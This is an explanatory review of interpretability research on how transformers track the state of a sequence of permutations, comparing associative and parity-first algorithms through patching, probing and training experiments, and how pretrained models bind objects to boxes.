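Take eight updates and the associative algorithm. The effect of the first update is at token 1 in the input. Layer 1 merges it into the block at token 2, layer 2 into the block at token 4, and layer 3 into the block at token 8, which gives the answer. In the sequential algorithm, the effect moves forward one token per layer. This is the shortest prefix that restores the answer in each case:

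| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On a chart of layers against tokens, the sequential boundary is a straight diagonal. The associative boundary is a curve, and it doubles at every layer only when the number of updates is a power of two. With 100 updates, the merging rule puts the boundary at tokens 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 36 and 100 after layers 0 to 7.

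The parallel algorithm should produce an L-shaped pattern. Replacing a short prefix is enough up to the layer where the last token has collected its counts. After that, only replacing the whole sequence works, because the answer is already at the last token.

For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on how the experimenter changes the first update. If one swap replaces another, as in the earlier example with answers BCA and CAB, the parity stays the same, so patching only has to restore the second register, and the boundary follows the associative curve. If a rotation replaces the swap, the final parity changes too. Once the early layers have stored the wrong parity at the last token, patching earlier tokens can restore the rest of the answer but not its parity. Averaged over both kinds of change, the chart should have a middle region in which patching restores about half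 of the original preference.

### Why a match is not proof

A matching signature is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. Two models could produce the same doubling boundary even if one stored each block as a list of where every position goes and the other stored it as a parity and a rotation. A model that merged short blocks using memorized combinations would also look much the same on the sequences it gets right.

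The curves are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. If a model needs two layers for each merge, the readable share still grows exponentially, but by a factor of about 1.4 per layer instead of 2. A small model has only about a dozen layers, so there are few data points for distinguishing one kind of rapid growth from another.

A mismatch is more informative. For example, if patching the first few tokens stops having an effect several layers before patching the rest of the prefix does, the model isn't collecting everything in one parallel step.

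## Which algorithm do models learn when trained on permutations?

Small transformers trained on permutations usually learn either the associative algorithm (AA) or the parity-associative algorithm (PAA). Li and colleagues found this in two families of models at several sizes. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data sometimes led to different algorithms. The researchers found no evidence that any model applies the updates one at a time or solves the whole problem in a fixed number of layers.

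Every model in these experiments was trained on permutations, whether it started from random weights or from weights pretrained on ordinary text. The results therefore show what a transformer can learn from this task, but not how a released model handles a list of swaps without such training.

### A correct state after every update

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations for both S3 and S5, and kept 10 percent of them for analysis. Each permutation is a single token, and any member of the group can occur, so one update in S5 may move all five objects. After every token, the model must predict the current state. Training minimizes

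−[log p(s₁ | a₁) + log p(s₂ | a₁, a₂) + … + log p(s₁₀₀ | a₁, …, a₁₀₀)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct state after the updates so far. Each sequence thus contains 100 problems of increasing length, and the first is trivial because the state after one update is the update itself. Memorization can help only with the shortest ones, since there are more than 10⁷⁷ possible S3 sequences of full length.

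In most of the experiments, the researchers started with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They trained it on the permutation data for 20 passes. To see what determines which algorithm a model learns, they also trained other sizes of Pythia and several sizes of GPT-2, with pretrained and random starting weights and up to 12 different data orders.

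The trained models are almost perfect on new sequences up to about the training length. This rules out one update per layer for a 12-layer model, which would cover only the first 12 updates. The associative algorithm's seven merges and the four-layer parallel method for S3 would both fit into 12 layers, so accuracy alone can't distinguish between them.

### Patching the start of the sequence

The main experiment uses prefix patching, which changes the first permutation and then restores the original hidden states of the first t tokens at one layer. The normalised logit difference (NLD), the fraction introduced earlier, measures the effect. Suppose the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer is 6 in the original run, −6 in the altered run and 3 after patching. The patch has recovered 9 of the 12 points between the two runs, so the NLD is 0.75.

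The charts fell into two groups. In both, the prefix that has to be restored grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it should if the model merges blocks. Applying one update per layer would have produced a straight diagonal. The second group also has a middle region where patching restores only part of the original preference, as expected under PAA. The patterns were stable across 200 pairs of S3 sequences.

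Li and colleagues then separated the pairs in which the changed permutation preserves the final parity from those in which it reverses the parity. In AA models, both kinds produce the same exponential curve, so these models compute the parity along with the rest of the state. In PAA models, only the pairs with equal parity produce that curve. For the other pairs, the chart looks more like the L-shape of a parallel computation, with the parity settled at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring the prefix before those layers gives an answer with the original parity, while restoring it after them gives one with the wrong parity.

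A partial score can therefore mean that the model has combined information from both runs. Suppose the original sequence ends in an even order and the altered one in an odd order. After the parity is settled, patching can restore the rest of the original state while the parity remains odd. The model may then output a third order that neither run produced. If it gives the two runs' answers equal probability, the difference between their log-probabilities is 0, and the NLD in the numerical example above would be 0.5.

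Two further tests replaced hidden states with zeros. The first zeroed every state from a chosen token through the second-to-last. The length of the stretch that researchers could zero without changing the answer grew exponentially with layer depth, which fits a model in which the last token already holds its neighbours' information. The second test zeroed one token at a time. Almost every token mattered in the early layers, but the important ones were increasingly far apart in later layers. Both results held for AA and PAA models, so they support merging in general but don't show which algorithm a model uses.

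For S3, the missing L-shape in the AA charts is more interesting than the missing diagonal, because a 12-layer model has enough layers for the parallel method. PAA models learn that method's first step, the parity count. They then merge blocks to get the rest, although a signed count of rotations would have been enough.

### When probes can read the state and its parity

Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to read the state and, separately, its parity. The state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth in all the models they examined, on both S3 and S5. They also measured its accuracy on S3 sequences of different lengths, from 5 to 100 updates, and found that deeper layers contain the final states of exponentially longer sequences.

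The parity probe distinguished the two algorithms. In PAA models, it could decode the parity several layers before the state probe could decode the full state. At around the second layer, the state probe gave the correct S3 order a probability of about one third, as expected if it could distinguish only odd from even orders. The patching estimate for the parity computation was slightly later, at layers 3 to 5, but both estimates are in the first half of the network.

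In some AA models, the parity probe failed at every layer, including the last, where the model had the complete answer. In others, such as a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on S3, it succeeded only at the last layer. The probe can fail at the last layer because a model can represent all six orders without a flat boundary separating the odd ones from the even ones, as the circle example in the previous section showed. The sign of AA is therefore that the probe fails at the early layers, whether or not it succeeds at the last.

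The accuracy of ten probes trained on different parts of the S3 data varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This shows that the measurements are reliable for these models, but not that other training runs would give the same results. The agreement between probing and patching is better evidence, since every model with the probe pattern of AA also had the patching pattern of AA, and the same was true of PAA.

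### How PAA models arrange the six orders

The PAA algorithm does not specify what a model stores besides the parity, so Li and colleagues looked at the hidden states near the last layer of PAA models trained on S3. In these states, the six orders form a triangular prism. One direction separates the three even orders from the three odd ones, and the position within the triangle divides the orders into three pairs, each with one even and one odd member.

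The pairs differ from model to model. One possible arrangement is:

| Corner of the triangle | Even order | Odd order | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | BAC | C is last |
| 2 | CAB | ACB | B is last |
| 3 | BCA | CBA | A is last |

A model with this arrangement stores which object is last and uses the parity to determine the order of the other two. The three even orders in S3 can be paired with the three odd ones in six ways, and any of these gives a PAA model a similarly compact description of the group. Each pair identifies which object is in a particular place in three of the pairings, and where a particular object is in the other three.

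Li and colleagues suggest that the different arrangements may correspond to different sets of basic moves that can be combined to produce all six permutations. In algebra, the pairs are cosets, classes of states that share partial information. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) uses cosets to analyse models trained on the same kind of task.

The picture for S5 is less complete. In one PAA model, three directions show the parity and four clusters. The clusters correspond to the position of object 1, except that positions 4 and 5 share a cluster. Parity and the exact position of object 1 would together still leave 12 of the 120 orders possible, so the model must store the remaining information in other directions.

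### Attention to odd permutations

PAA models contain attention heads that concentrate on odd permutations, as one might expect if the models compute parity first. Li and colleagues call these parity heads and score them by how often they give significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. They measured this at many points in the sequence, from the fifth update to the 80th for S3 and the 50th for S5. The table shows the three highest scores in each type of model, averaged over 100 examples.

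| Task and algorithm | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, PAA | 90% | 86% | 67% |
| S3, AA | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| S5, PAA | 84% | 81% | 50% |
| S5, AA | 6% | 4% | 3% |

All the high-scoring heads are in the first four layers. Some attend mainly to odd permutations in the middle of the sequence and others to later ones, so the model may divide the count among several heads.

These scores show where the attention goes, but not that the model needs these heads to compute the parity. The explanation is also incomplete, because attention weights always sum to one. A head that spread its attention evenly over the odd permutations and ignored everything else could pass on the same average for three of them as for thirty, so some additional signal has to supply their number.

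In AA models, Li and colleagues looked for the tree of merges. They drew only the strongest attention links leading to the final answer and found that, with each layer, the links reached further back and connected tokens that were further apart. The trees also had redundant and crossing links. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap, because the model has to predict the state at every token, not just the last. The diagrams cover only three sample sequences and leave out most of the attention, so they are weaker evidence than the patching results.

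### What cutoff lengths reveal

The models' final states also give some evidence about which algorithm they learned. Li and colleagues took models trained on sequences of 100 updates, tested them on sequences of other lengths, and recorded the cutoff length, where accuracy falls below 98 percent. They measured it for both the full state and its parity. A wrong order still counted as correct on parity if it and the right order were both odd or both even.

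The models were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, then accuracy dropped steeply. AA models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than PAA models did. In AA models, state and parity accuracy dropped at the same length, while in PAA models parity accuracy held up to a much greater length than state accuracy.

A correct state always has the correct parity, so the parity cutoff can never be shorter than the state cutoff. How much longer it is depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Suppose an S3 model computes parity only as part of the state, and outputs one of the five wrong orders at random when it makes a mistake. Two of those five have the right parity. When parity accuracy has dropped to 98 percent, state accuracy is about 97 percent, so the two cutoffs are almost the same length if accuracy falls steeply.

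If the model computes the parity separately, it can lose track of everything else and still get the parity right. In the extreme case, it would choose at random among the orders with the correct parity, and would get the full state right one time in 3 for S3 and one time in 60 for S5. A long gap between the cutoffs therefore shows that the model has a separate and more durable way of computing parity. This test needs only the model's answers, but it can't show how the model computes the rest of the state, so the patching and probing results are also necessary.

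Li and colleagues consider that second part the weak point of PAA. Models seem to have trouble learning a reliable rule for merging the information that remains once the parity is known, and some may rely partly on memorized combinations. An AA model instead merges complete permutations, using the same rule for blocks of any length.

### Parity first, or everything together

Early in training, it is already visible which algorithm a model will learn. Models that learn AA improve on parity and state at the same time. Models that learn PAA first learn the parity over the full 100 updates, and only then begin to predict the exact state. AA models also tend to learn faster and finish with a lower training loss. Both kinds learn short sequences first, then longer ones.

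Parity is an attractive first step because it immediately reduces the training loss. A model that guesses evenly among the six orders of S3 has a loss of log 6, or 1.79, per prediction. Knowing the parity leaves three orders and lowers the loss to log 3, or 1.10. In S5, it lowers the loss from 4.79 to 4.09. The reduction is the same in both cases, but it is 39 percent of the starting loss for S3 and only 14 percent for S5.

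Because the difference appears so early, Li and colleagues could compare many training runs without fully analysing each model's internals. They classified models by their cutoff patterns after 10,000 training steps, about 7 percent of full training at the stated settings. The comparisons below therefore depend on an early behavioural test. Some models fitted neither pattern.

### Architecture and starting weights

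Architecture, size, starting weights and data order together determine which algorithm a model learns. Li and colleagues varied each of them and found that architecture and starting weights mattered most. GPT-2 models split about evenly between AA and PAA, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn AA if they started from pretrained weights and PAA if they started from random ones.

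Model size had little effect within either family. From this, MIT's news article about the research, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), suggests that fine-tuning a much larger model such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results. That is a long extrapolation from the small models in the study.

The reason for the difference between the families is unclear. Pythia uses rotary position encodings, runs attention and the small network within each layer in parallel, and has separate weights for reading and predicting tokens. GPT-2 differs in all these respects. The experiments compare complete designs, so they can't isolate the effect of any one feature. They also don't support a general rule that pretraining favours AA, since pretraining made no clear difference for GPT-2.

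### Steering models towards either algorithm

An intermediate task can make the outcome much more predictable. Li and colleagues first trained models on something other than full permutation composition, then switched to the usual S3 task. These are the main results:

| Starting weights and intermediate task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no intermediate task | about half AA, half PAA | mostly PAA |
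| Random, topic-model text | AA | AA |
| Random, parity prediction | PAA | PAA |

The topic-model text consists of 100-token documents whose only "words" are the six permutations of S3. A program generates each document from a mixture of four topics, each of which strongly favours a few of the permutations. In one topic, a single permutation accounts for 94 percent of the tokens. Information about which permutations have been common so far helps the model predict the next token, but the model never has to work out their combined effect. Even so, models with random starting weights always learned AA afterwards, and a second set of topics gave the same result.

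As a control, Li and colleagues used documents in which every permutation was equally likely at every position. Models could learn nothing from this text except that all six tokens are equally common, and it did not change the proportions of AA and PAA. Because the control gave models just as much exposure to the tokens, the effect of the topic text must come from its statistical structure.

It is harder to say why that structure leads to AA. Topic-model text steered models away from the parity shortcut, which is surprising because the best prediction in such text depends only on how often each permutation has occurred, not on the order. Parity depends only on those counts too.

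The effect of parity prediction is easier to understand, because the model first learns to output 1 for an odd final state and 0 for an even one, so it already has a parity mechanism when the main task begins. Pythia models with random weights tend to learn PAA anyway, so the researchers also tried parity prediction on pretrained Pythia models, which normally favour AA, and these consistently switched to PAA. Belinda Li told MIT that models that adopt a shortcut early in training begin to build it into their mechanisms and tend to generalize worse.

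While training models on the main task, Li and colleagues also had a linear classifier predict the parity from an early layer, such as the third, and added its error to the model's loss. This consistently produced PAA. When the classifier had to predict both the parity and the latest permutation, the models still learned PAA but typically generalized better, possibly because training on parity alone lets early layers discard information that the model needs for the rest of the state.

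Training on shorter sequences first did not help to select which algorithm a model learned. The researchers expected it to favour AA, because they thought parity might be less useful on short sequences. They trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10, then 25, 50 and finally 100 updates. Two learned AA and three learned PAA, much the same as without this schedule. All five handled 25 updates perfectly, but when training moved to 50, only the AA models could extend what they had learned.

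### The same task in English sentences

In one attempt to get closer to ordinary language, Li and colleagues rewrote the S3 updates as instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and "Rotate the last item to the front", and trained Pythia-160M to predict the final order at the last full stop. They again compared pretrained and random starting weights.

In both cases, patching and state probes indicated that the model merges the updates into longer blocks. But pretraining had the opposite effect to the one in the symbolic task. The pretrained model showed signs of PAA, with the parity readable well before the state. In the model that started from random weights, parity and state became readable at about the same rate. That is closer to AA, although the researchers are unsure whether it is exactly the same algorithm.

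The pretrained model also reached the answer in surprisingly few layers. Li and colleagues suspect that it used its existing knowledge of English, and perhaps some ability to track states that it had before the training, but the experiment can't separate the two. The patching charts are also harder to read, because the instructions vary in length and prefixes with the same number of tokens can contain different numbers of updates. The reversal may not be a general tendency, since the charts show only one model with each kind of starting weights, and in the symbolic task a different data order sometimes changed the algorithm.

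Models were also trained on the correct final state in the English version, so it doesn't settle whether they use the same mechanisms to track situations in ordinary text. Li and colleagues leave that question open, and they called it the most important one in an earlier version of their paper. Tang and colleagues found that, in text about objects, models gather information in parallel at the last token, once the question is clear.

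## Do other training experiments find the same algorithms?

Other training experiments partly find the same algorithms. Transformers in newer experiments also tend to learn parity, or a similar count, before the exact state, but many small ones never learn much more than that. Few of the newer models seem to use the associative algorithm.

Most of this evidence comes from *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, which Zhiyu Zhang and Yupeng Li published in September 2026. Their standard model is a four-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and the same layer design as Pythia. They train it from random weights on sequences of 100 updates, with the correct state as the target after each update. They then examine which states the model can still distinguish when it can no longer identify the exact one.

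### Classes of states

A model that tracks only parity can distinguish ABC from BAC, but not from BCA, because parity divides the six orders of S3 into two classes of three, even and odd. These are the simplest example of quotient classes, which are sets of states that a model can track as classes without distinguishing the states within them. This requires that the class of the old state and the class of the update together determine the class of the new state. For example, two odd permutations always combine to make an even one.

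The clearest example in the study is A4, the 12 even rearrangements of four objects. Parity is no help here, because every state is even. But the states fall into three classes of four. If one cuts the row in the middle, the class says which object is on the same side as A:

| On the same side as A | States |
|---|---|
| B | ABCD, BADC, CDAB, DCBA |
| C | ACDB, CABD, DBAC, BDCA |
| D | ADBC, DACB, BCAD, CBDA |

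Each update moves the state forward by zero, one or two classes, and these steps add up modulo 3. The class is therefore a simple counter, like parity but with three values instead of two.

Zhang and Li tested a trained model on 8,192 new sequences and averaged its accuracy over updates 17 to 100. The model's answer was in the right four-member class 99.96 percent of the time and exactly right 24.98 percent of the time. It put only 0.05 percent of its probability outside the right class and divided the rest almost perfectly evenly among the four members. Linear probes on the last layer of such models could identify the class but did no better than chance at identifying which member was the true state.

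The same pattern holds for other sets of permutations. These are the results of three training runs for each set, with twice the usual training for A4:

| Possible states | Class size | Right class | Exact state | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (6) | 3 | 99.9% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| A4 (12) | 4 | 99.97% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| S4 (24) | 12 | 99.8–99.98% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| S5 (120) | 60 | 79–99.99% | 1.3–1.7% | 0.8% |
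| A5 (60) | 60 | only one class | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| C8 (8) | 1 | same as exact | 98.5–99.5% | 12.5% |

C8, the eight rotations of a ring, is a control. The order of rotations doesn't matter, so counting them is enough to find the exact state, which the network does almost perfectly. By contrast, no count helps to narrow down the state in A5, and the models stay at chance. In S3, S4 and S5 the classes are just the two parities, so these models have learned the first half of PAA and little of the second.

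In theory, four layers are enough to solve S3 at any length, using the parity and signed rotations described earlier. The trained models learned to compute the parity but not the signed rotations. Li and colleagues likewise did not find the full method in their 12-layer models.

### What a model can know without the order

Each class in the table is a count, so reordering the updates cannot change it. If the model also spreads its probability evenly within the class, all its predicted probabilities should stay the same. Zhang and Li checked this by shuffling the updates before each position and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 bit for completely different ones. The models still track the exact state for the first few updates. After that, the average change in 28 runs was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits.

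They also prove a limit on order-blind models, meaning models whose answers depend only on which updates occurred and how often. For sequences of three or more updates, such a model can report a property of the final state correctly on every sequence if and only if the property is the same for all members of each of these classes.

To see why, take three updates x, y and z, and exchange the last two. The counts don't change, so the model must answer alike for xyz and xzy, although the final states may differ. Since x can be anything, this links pairs of states throughout the set, and repeating the exchange with other updates connects every member of a class to every other. (The classes in question are those that remain after treating every commutator, "do x, do y, undo x, undo y", as if it did nothing. The four swaps that turned ABC into CAB are a commutator, since a swap undoes itself.)

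A second theorem concerns guessing. With f states in a class and updates drawn evenly from the whole group, the best exact accuracy C that any order-blind model can reach after t updates satisfies

1/f ≤ C ≤ 1/f + (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2ᵗ⁺¹).

The second term quickly shrinks toward zero. On A4, the best possible guesser that ignores the order of the updates is right 50 percent of the time after three updates, 27 percent after eight and about 25.02 percent after 17. The trained models are therefore about as accurate as that guesser. This doesn't prove that they ignore the order completely, and the theorem doesn't explain why training produces such models.

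### Why training stalls

More training helped surprisingly little. Zhang and Li trained one S4 model for five million steps, compared with 74,219 in the standard runs, but its exact accuracy still fell below 75 percent after nine updates. After more updates than that, it got the parity right 99.7 percent of the time but guessed among the 12 remaining orders.

Progress may stall because the training examples cancel out. Suppose two sequences end in ABCD and BADC, and the network can't tell them apart. The first pushes its weights towards answering ABCD, the second towards BADC, and the average push is close to zero. In nine models, the combined push at the fortieth update was 0.8 to 3.3 percent of the sum of the individual pushes' sizes. But when the researchers altered the training signal to break the balance, the range of exact tracking did not grow, so they leave open whether cancellation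 causes the stall.

### Easier sets of updates

What the network learns also depends on which updates it sees. Some of the study's runs used D4, the eight ways to turn or flip a square. With all eight updates allowed, models typically narrowed the state to two possibilities and guessed between them. With only a quarter-turn and a flip allowed, three-layer GPT-2-style models got the exact state right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

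They did so with a method that is neither AA nor PAA. On this restricted input, the parities of three counts determine the state: quarter-turns, flips, and quarter-turns at even places in the sequence. "Turn, flip" and "flip, turn" contain the same updates, but the turn is at an even place only in the second, so the third parity differs.

Zhang and Li confirmed this by patching. They made a second sequence by changing one update at an odd position and one at an even position, then copied its hidden states into the original run at odd positions only. The answer moved towards the one expected if only the odd-position update had changed. If the hidden states had held the products of all updates so far, the result would have depended on which change came later. In a follow-up with 18 criteria fixed in advance, one new model met all of them and the other met 14.

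The method is a clear case of a transformer learning a parallel count, but it fails when a third update, "do nothing", is added, because that update shifts later turns between odd and even places without flipping anything. Models trained on all three updates stayed accurate for only 23 to 26 updates and then guessed between two states.

Restricted inputs can also produce finer classes. One S4 model that saw only odd permutations learned to sort the 24 arrangements into six classes of four, which is equivalent to tracking S3 and requires using the order of the updates. It almost always identified the right class for 20 updates, and was right 72 percent of the time after 100. So counting updates without regard to their order is common in these experiments, but it is not a general limit on what transformers learn.

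### Merging blocks and taking single steps

The classes are also indirect evidence of how the computation proceeds. "Object A is in second place" is a useful summary for someone who applies one update at a time, because a swap of positions 2 and 3 then puts A third. Such a summary doesn't work for merging blocks, because a later block summarized as "whatever starts first ends third" doesn't determine where an object that arrives in second place ends up.

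Zhang and Li prove that if summaries of any two blocks can be merged into a summary of the whole, the states with the same summary must form quotient classes. Step-by-step tracking also allows states to be divided into the right cosets of a subgroup, of which quotient classes are a special case. Dividing states by the location of object A is one example of a division into right cosets.

Recurrent networks of the same size do use these extra divisions. On A5, six of them went through a stage in which they could identify the positions of two of the five objects but not which of the three even arrangements of the rest was correct. All six then reached almost exact tracking, though one later lost it. By contrast, in five S5 transformers that the researchers checked every 50 training steps, the model tracked only parity in every partial stage. The only transformer setup that showed an extra division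 fed each position's final hidden state into the next position, which makes the network partly recurrent.

Patching shows a similar contrast. In the recurrent networks, replacing a few components of the carried vector made the next 50 predictions follow the replacement's class 90 to 99.9 percent of the time. In 40 transformers, the researchers replaced the whole hidden state at the fifty-first update, just before the last layer. One update later, the median model followed the replacement's class 0.9 percent of the time and the original class 96.8 percent. The transformers evidently don't pass the state from each token to the next. The test is imperfect, because the replacement sometimes failed to change even the answer at its own position. It also can't distinguish a count from a tree of merged blocks.

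### The runs closest to the associative claim

Two further experiments are directly relevant to AA. In the first, Zhang and Li trained the Pythia-160M architecture on S3 with 3, 4, 7 or 12 of its layers, using eight sets of random starting weights. They classified the models after 10,000 steps, the same early point Li and colleagues used. In the second, they trained much narrower models on S5 at three depths, with 36 combinations of starting weights and data order. The exact cutoff is the cutoff length for the full state.

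| Layers | S3: median exact cutoff | S3: parity first | S5: parity first | S5: associative-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 7 of 8 | | |
| 4 | 9 | 5 of 8 | 33 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 7 | 15 | 7 of 8 | | |
| 8 | | | 28 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 | 39 | 7 of 8 | 31 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Models with more layers clearly track S3 exactly over more updates. If every layer merged blocks perfectly, the cutoff would double with each added layer, from 8 updates at three layers to 128 at seven. The median cutoff grows much more slowly, doubling about every three and a half layers. These models were far from fully trained, and the deeper ones also had more parameters, so the figures are not limits on what each depth can do.

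The labels in the S5 columns describe only the models' answers. A run counts as associative-like if its exact cutoff is at least 20 updates and its parity cutoff is within 5 of that, and as parity-first if its parity cutoff is at least 20 and exceeds its exact cutoff by at least 20. The remaining S5 runs made no real progress. Nobody patched these models to look for merged blocks, so it is unknown whether a parity-first model merges blocks for the rest of the state, as PAA models do, or has learned only parity.

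All but two of the runs began from random weights. One of the two started from the released Pythia-160M and was associative-like on S3. Of three runs with the same design but random weights, two were also associative-like and one was parity-first. The other pretrained run started from the smaller Pythia-70M and fell below the cutoff on both state and parity after only eight updates.

The two kinds of model also fail differently. Past its exact cutoff, the parity-first Pythia-160M spread its probability almost evenly over the three orders with the right parity. The associative-like models could be confidently wrong and put only half their probability on orders with the right parity.

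### What conflicts with the earlier study

Both studies use nearly the same inputs, sequences of 100 updates drawn uniformly from the whole group. Li and colleagues reused a fixed set of sequences, while Zhang and Li generated new ones throughout training. Each model processed about 18 million sequences in Li and colleagues' study and 19 million in Zhang and Li's standard runs. The models differ more, since Zhang and Li's standard model has a third as many layers as Pythia-160M and about a fiftieth of its parameters.

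The absence of AA on S5 is consistent with the earlier study, because the S5 experiments tested only the combination least likely to produce it. All 36 pairs on S5 used Pythia's design and random weights, which mostly led to PAA in the earlier study too. If AA occurred in more than about 8 percent of such runs, 36 runs without it would be unlikely, so the result makes "mostly PAA" more precise for small models. The result doesn't apply to GPT-2 or pretrained Pythia. The single pretrained Pythia-160M run agrees with the earlier finding that such models tend to learn AA.

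The studies differ on what models learn after parity. The PAA models of Li and colleagues went on to track the full state for about 100 updates, while most of the newer models tracked it for only a few. Model size probably explains much of the difference, because one 12-layer S5 model in the newer study reached 90 percent exact accuracy. A run of the earlier study's published S5 code in low-precision arithmetic stayed at chance, and Zhang and Li excluded it, so there is still no independent replication of the S5 result.

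### Does the state always appear at the same depth?

The layer at which a probe can read the state depends on the task as well as the network. *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (Jiang, 2026) compared transformers with several recurrent designs on parity and on nested brackets of several types, where the state is the list of brackets still open. On parity, the transformers built up a readable state gradually over their layers, while the recurrent models concentrated it in late layers. On brackets, the patterns were reversed. Fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M, a pretrained recurrent model, showed the same reversal.

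This makes it risky to assume that layer numbers from one task apply to another. PAA models have computed the parity by about the second layer on S3, but that doesn't imply that a model reading English will have worked out the contents of a box at a similar depth.

Probes may also read a state that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that probes could read several quantities from models trained on nested brackets, including the current depth of nesting and the most recent open bracket. The researchers found that intervening on some of these signals affected the models' predictions more than intervening on others.

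## How do pretrained models find where an object is after changes?

Pretrained models mostly seem to look up what is in a box when asked, collecting the relevant facts from across the text at once. Researchers searched for a running record of every box and did not find one. The main evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who studied models on the boxes puzzle without training them further. The lookup relies on the simpler skill of linking an object to its box when nothing changes. Earlier studies had already explained much of how models do that.

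### Linking an object to its box

Suppose a text states that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai one. To say where Bob lives, a model must know which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark both members of a pair with a matching signal, which they call a binding ID. In their account, the hidden state for country a in pair k is roughly a sum,

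f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. The hidden states for the people have the same form. When the question names Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding ID matches his.

If this is right, swapping the b(k) parts should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors by averaging over many texts, then added it to the first country's hidden state and subtracted it from the second's. The accuracy of LLaMA 30B fell from at least 99 percent to 3 percent or less, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's binding vectors instead had the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries' vectors brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent, since the pairs matched again. Adding random vectors instead hardly changed accuracy. They found binding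 IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

The binding ID seems to contain the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a small set of directions in the hidden states that encodes whether something came first, second or third in the text. Changing the hidden states along those directions changed which items the model linked. This is compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, that altering the position encodings so that Alice and Bob trade places hardly affects the answers. A model can record "second pair" in a hidden state while reading, and changing that state's position encoding afterwards leaves the record intact.

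### One question, step by step

The boxes puzzle without any updates works in a similar way. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama 7B texts that list the contents of seven boxes, in phrases such as "the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box Q contains the". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another, and found 72 attention heads that matter. The heads form four groups, which act in this order:

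| Heads | Where they act | What they do for Box Q |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | "Q" in the description | collect information from the phrase about the computer |
| Position detectors | "Q" in the question | look back at the earlier "Q" and pick up the object's place in the list |
| Position transmitters | the last word, "the" | pass that place on to later heads |
| Value fetchers | the last word, "the" | attend to the object in that place and copy "computer" |

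To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. The reduced model was right 66 percent of the time, the same as the full model, while chance accuracy was 14 percent. When they kept the same number of randomly chosen heads instead, the model was almost never right.

The middle two groups of heads mostly pass on an object's position in the list, rather than the object itself. In one text, for example, a book, a cup and a computer are in three boxes, and the question is about the third box. In another, the boxes hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the question is about the first. Copying these heads' output from the first run into the second tends to make the model answer "cross", the third object in the second text. If the heads carried the word "computer", the model would answer "computer" instead.

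Versions of Llama 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 percent of the time, and in those versions the original 72 heads alone reached 72 or 73 percent. Fine-tuning had therefore improved an existing mechanism and added more heads to it. This gives some reason to think we can learn about pretrained models from fine-tuned ones, but training on arithmetic is much less likely to teach a model a new way of tracking objects than training on a million permutation sequences with the state as the target.

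*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a later study using short stories, describes the general pattern, which it calls a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "second". One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the answer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to that token.

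In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers using two lookbacks in a row. The first uses the character and the container to determine whether the answer is the first or second drink, and the second uses that result to retrieve the drink's name.

Patching shows a stage at which the model has found the right drink's position but has not yet retrieved the drink. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In another story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the tea story into the original. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to tea. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong in both stories. The hidden state at those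 layers must have represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. This happened in all 80 cases they tried.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to work this way because a story comes before the questions about it. Working out every possible answer in advance would be wasteful, so the model labels what may matter and looks it up once it reaches the question.

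### When position is not enough

Order of mention works well for two or three pairs but becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three signals. They separated them by patching between two texts, as in this example:

| | Who loves what | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
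| Other text | Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the other text into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the hidden state carries a position, here "second", the answer becomes jam. If it carries the name in the question, Ann, the answer becomes ale. If it carries a direct pointer to the answer, the answer becomes pie. They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

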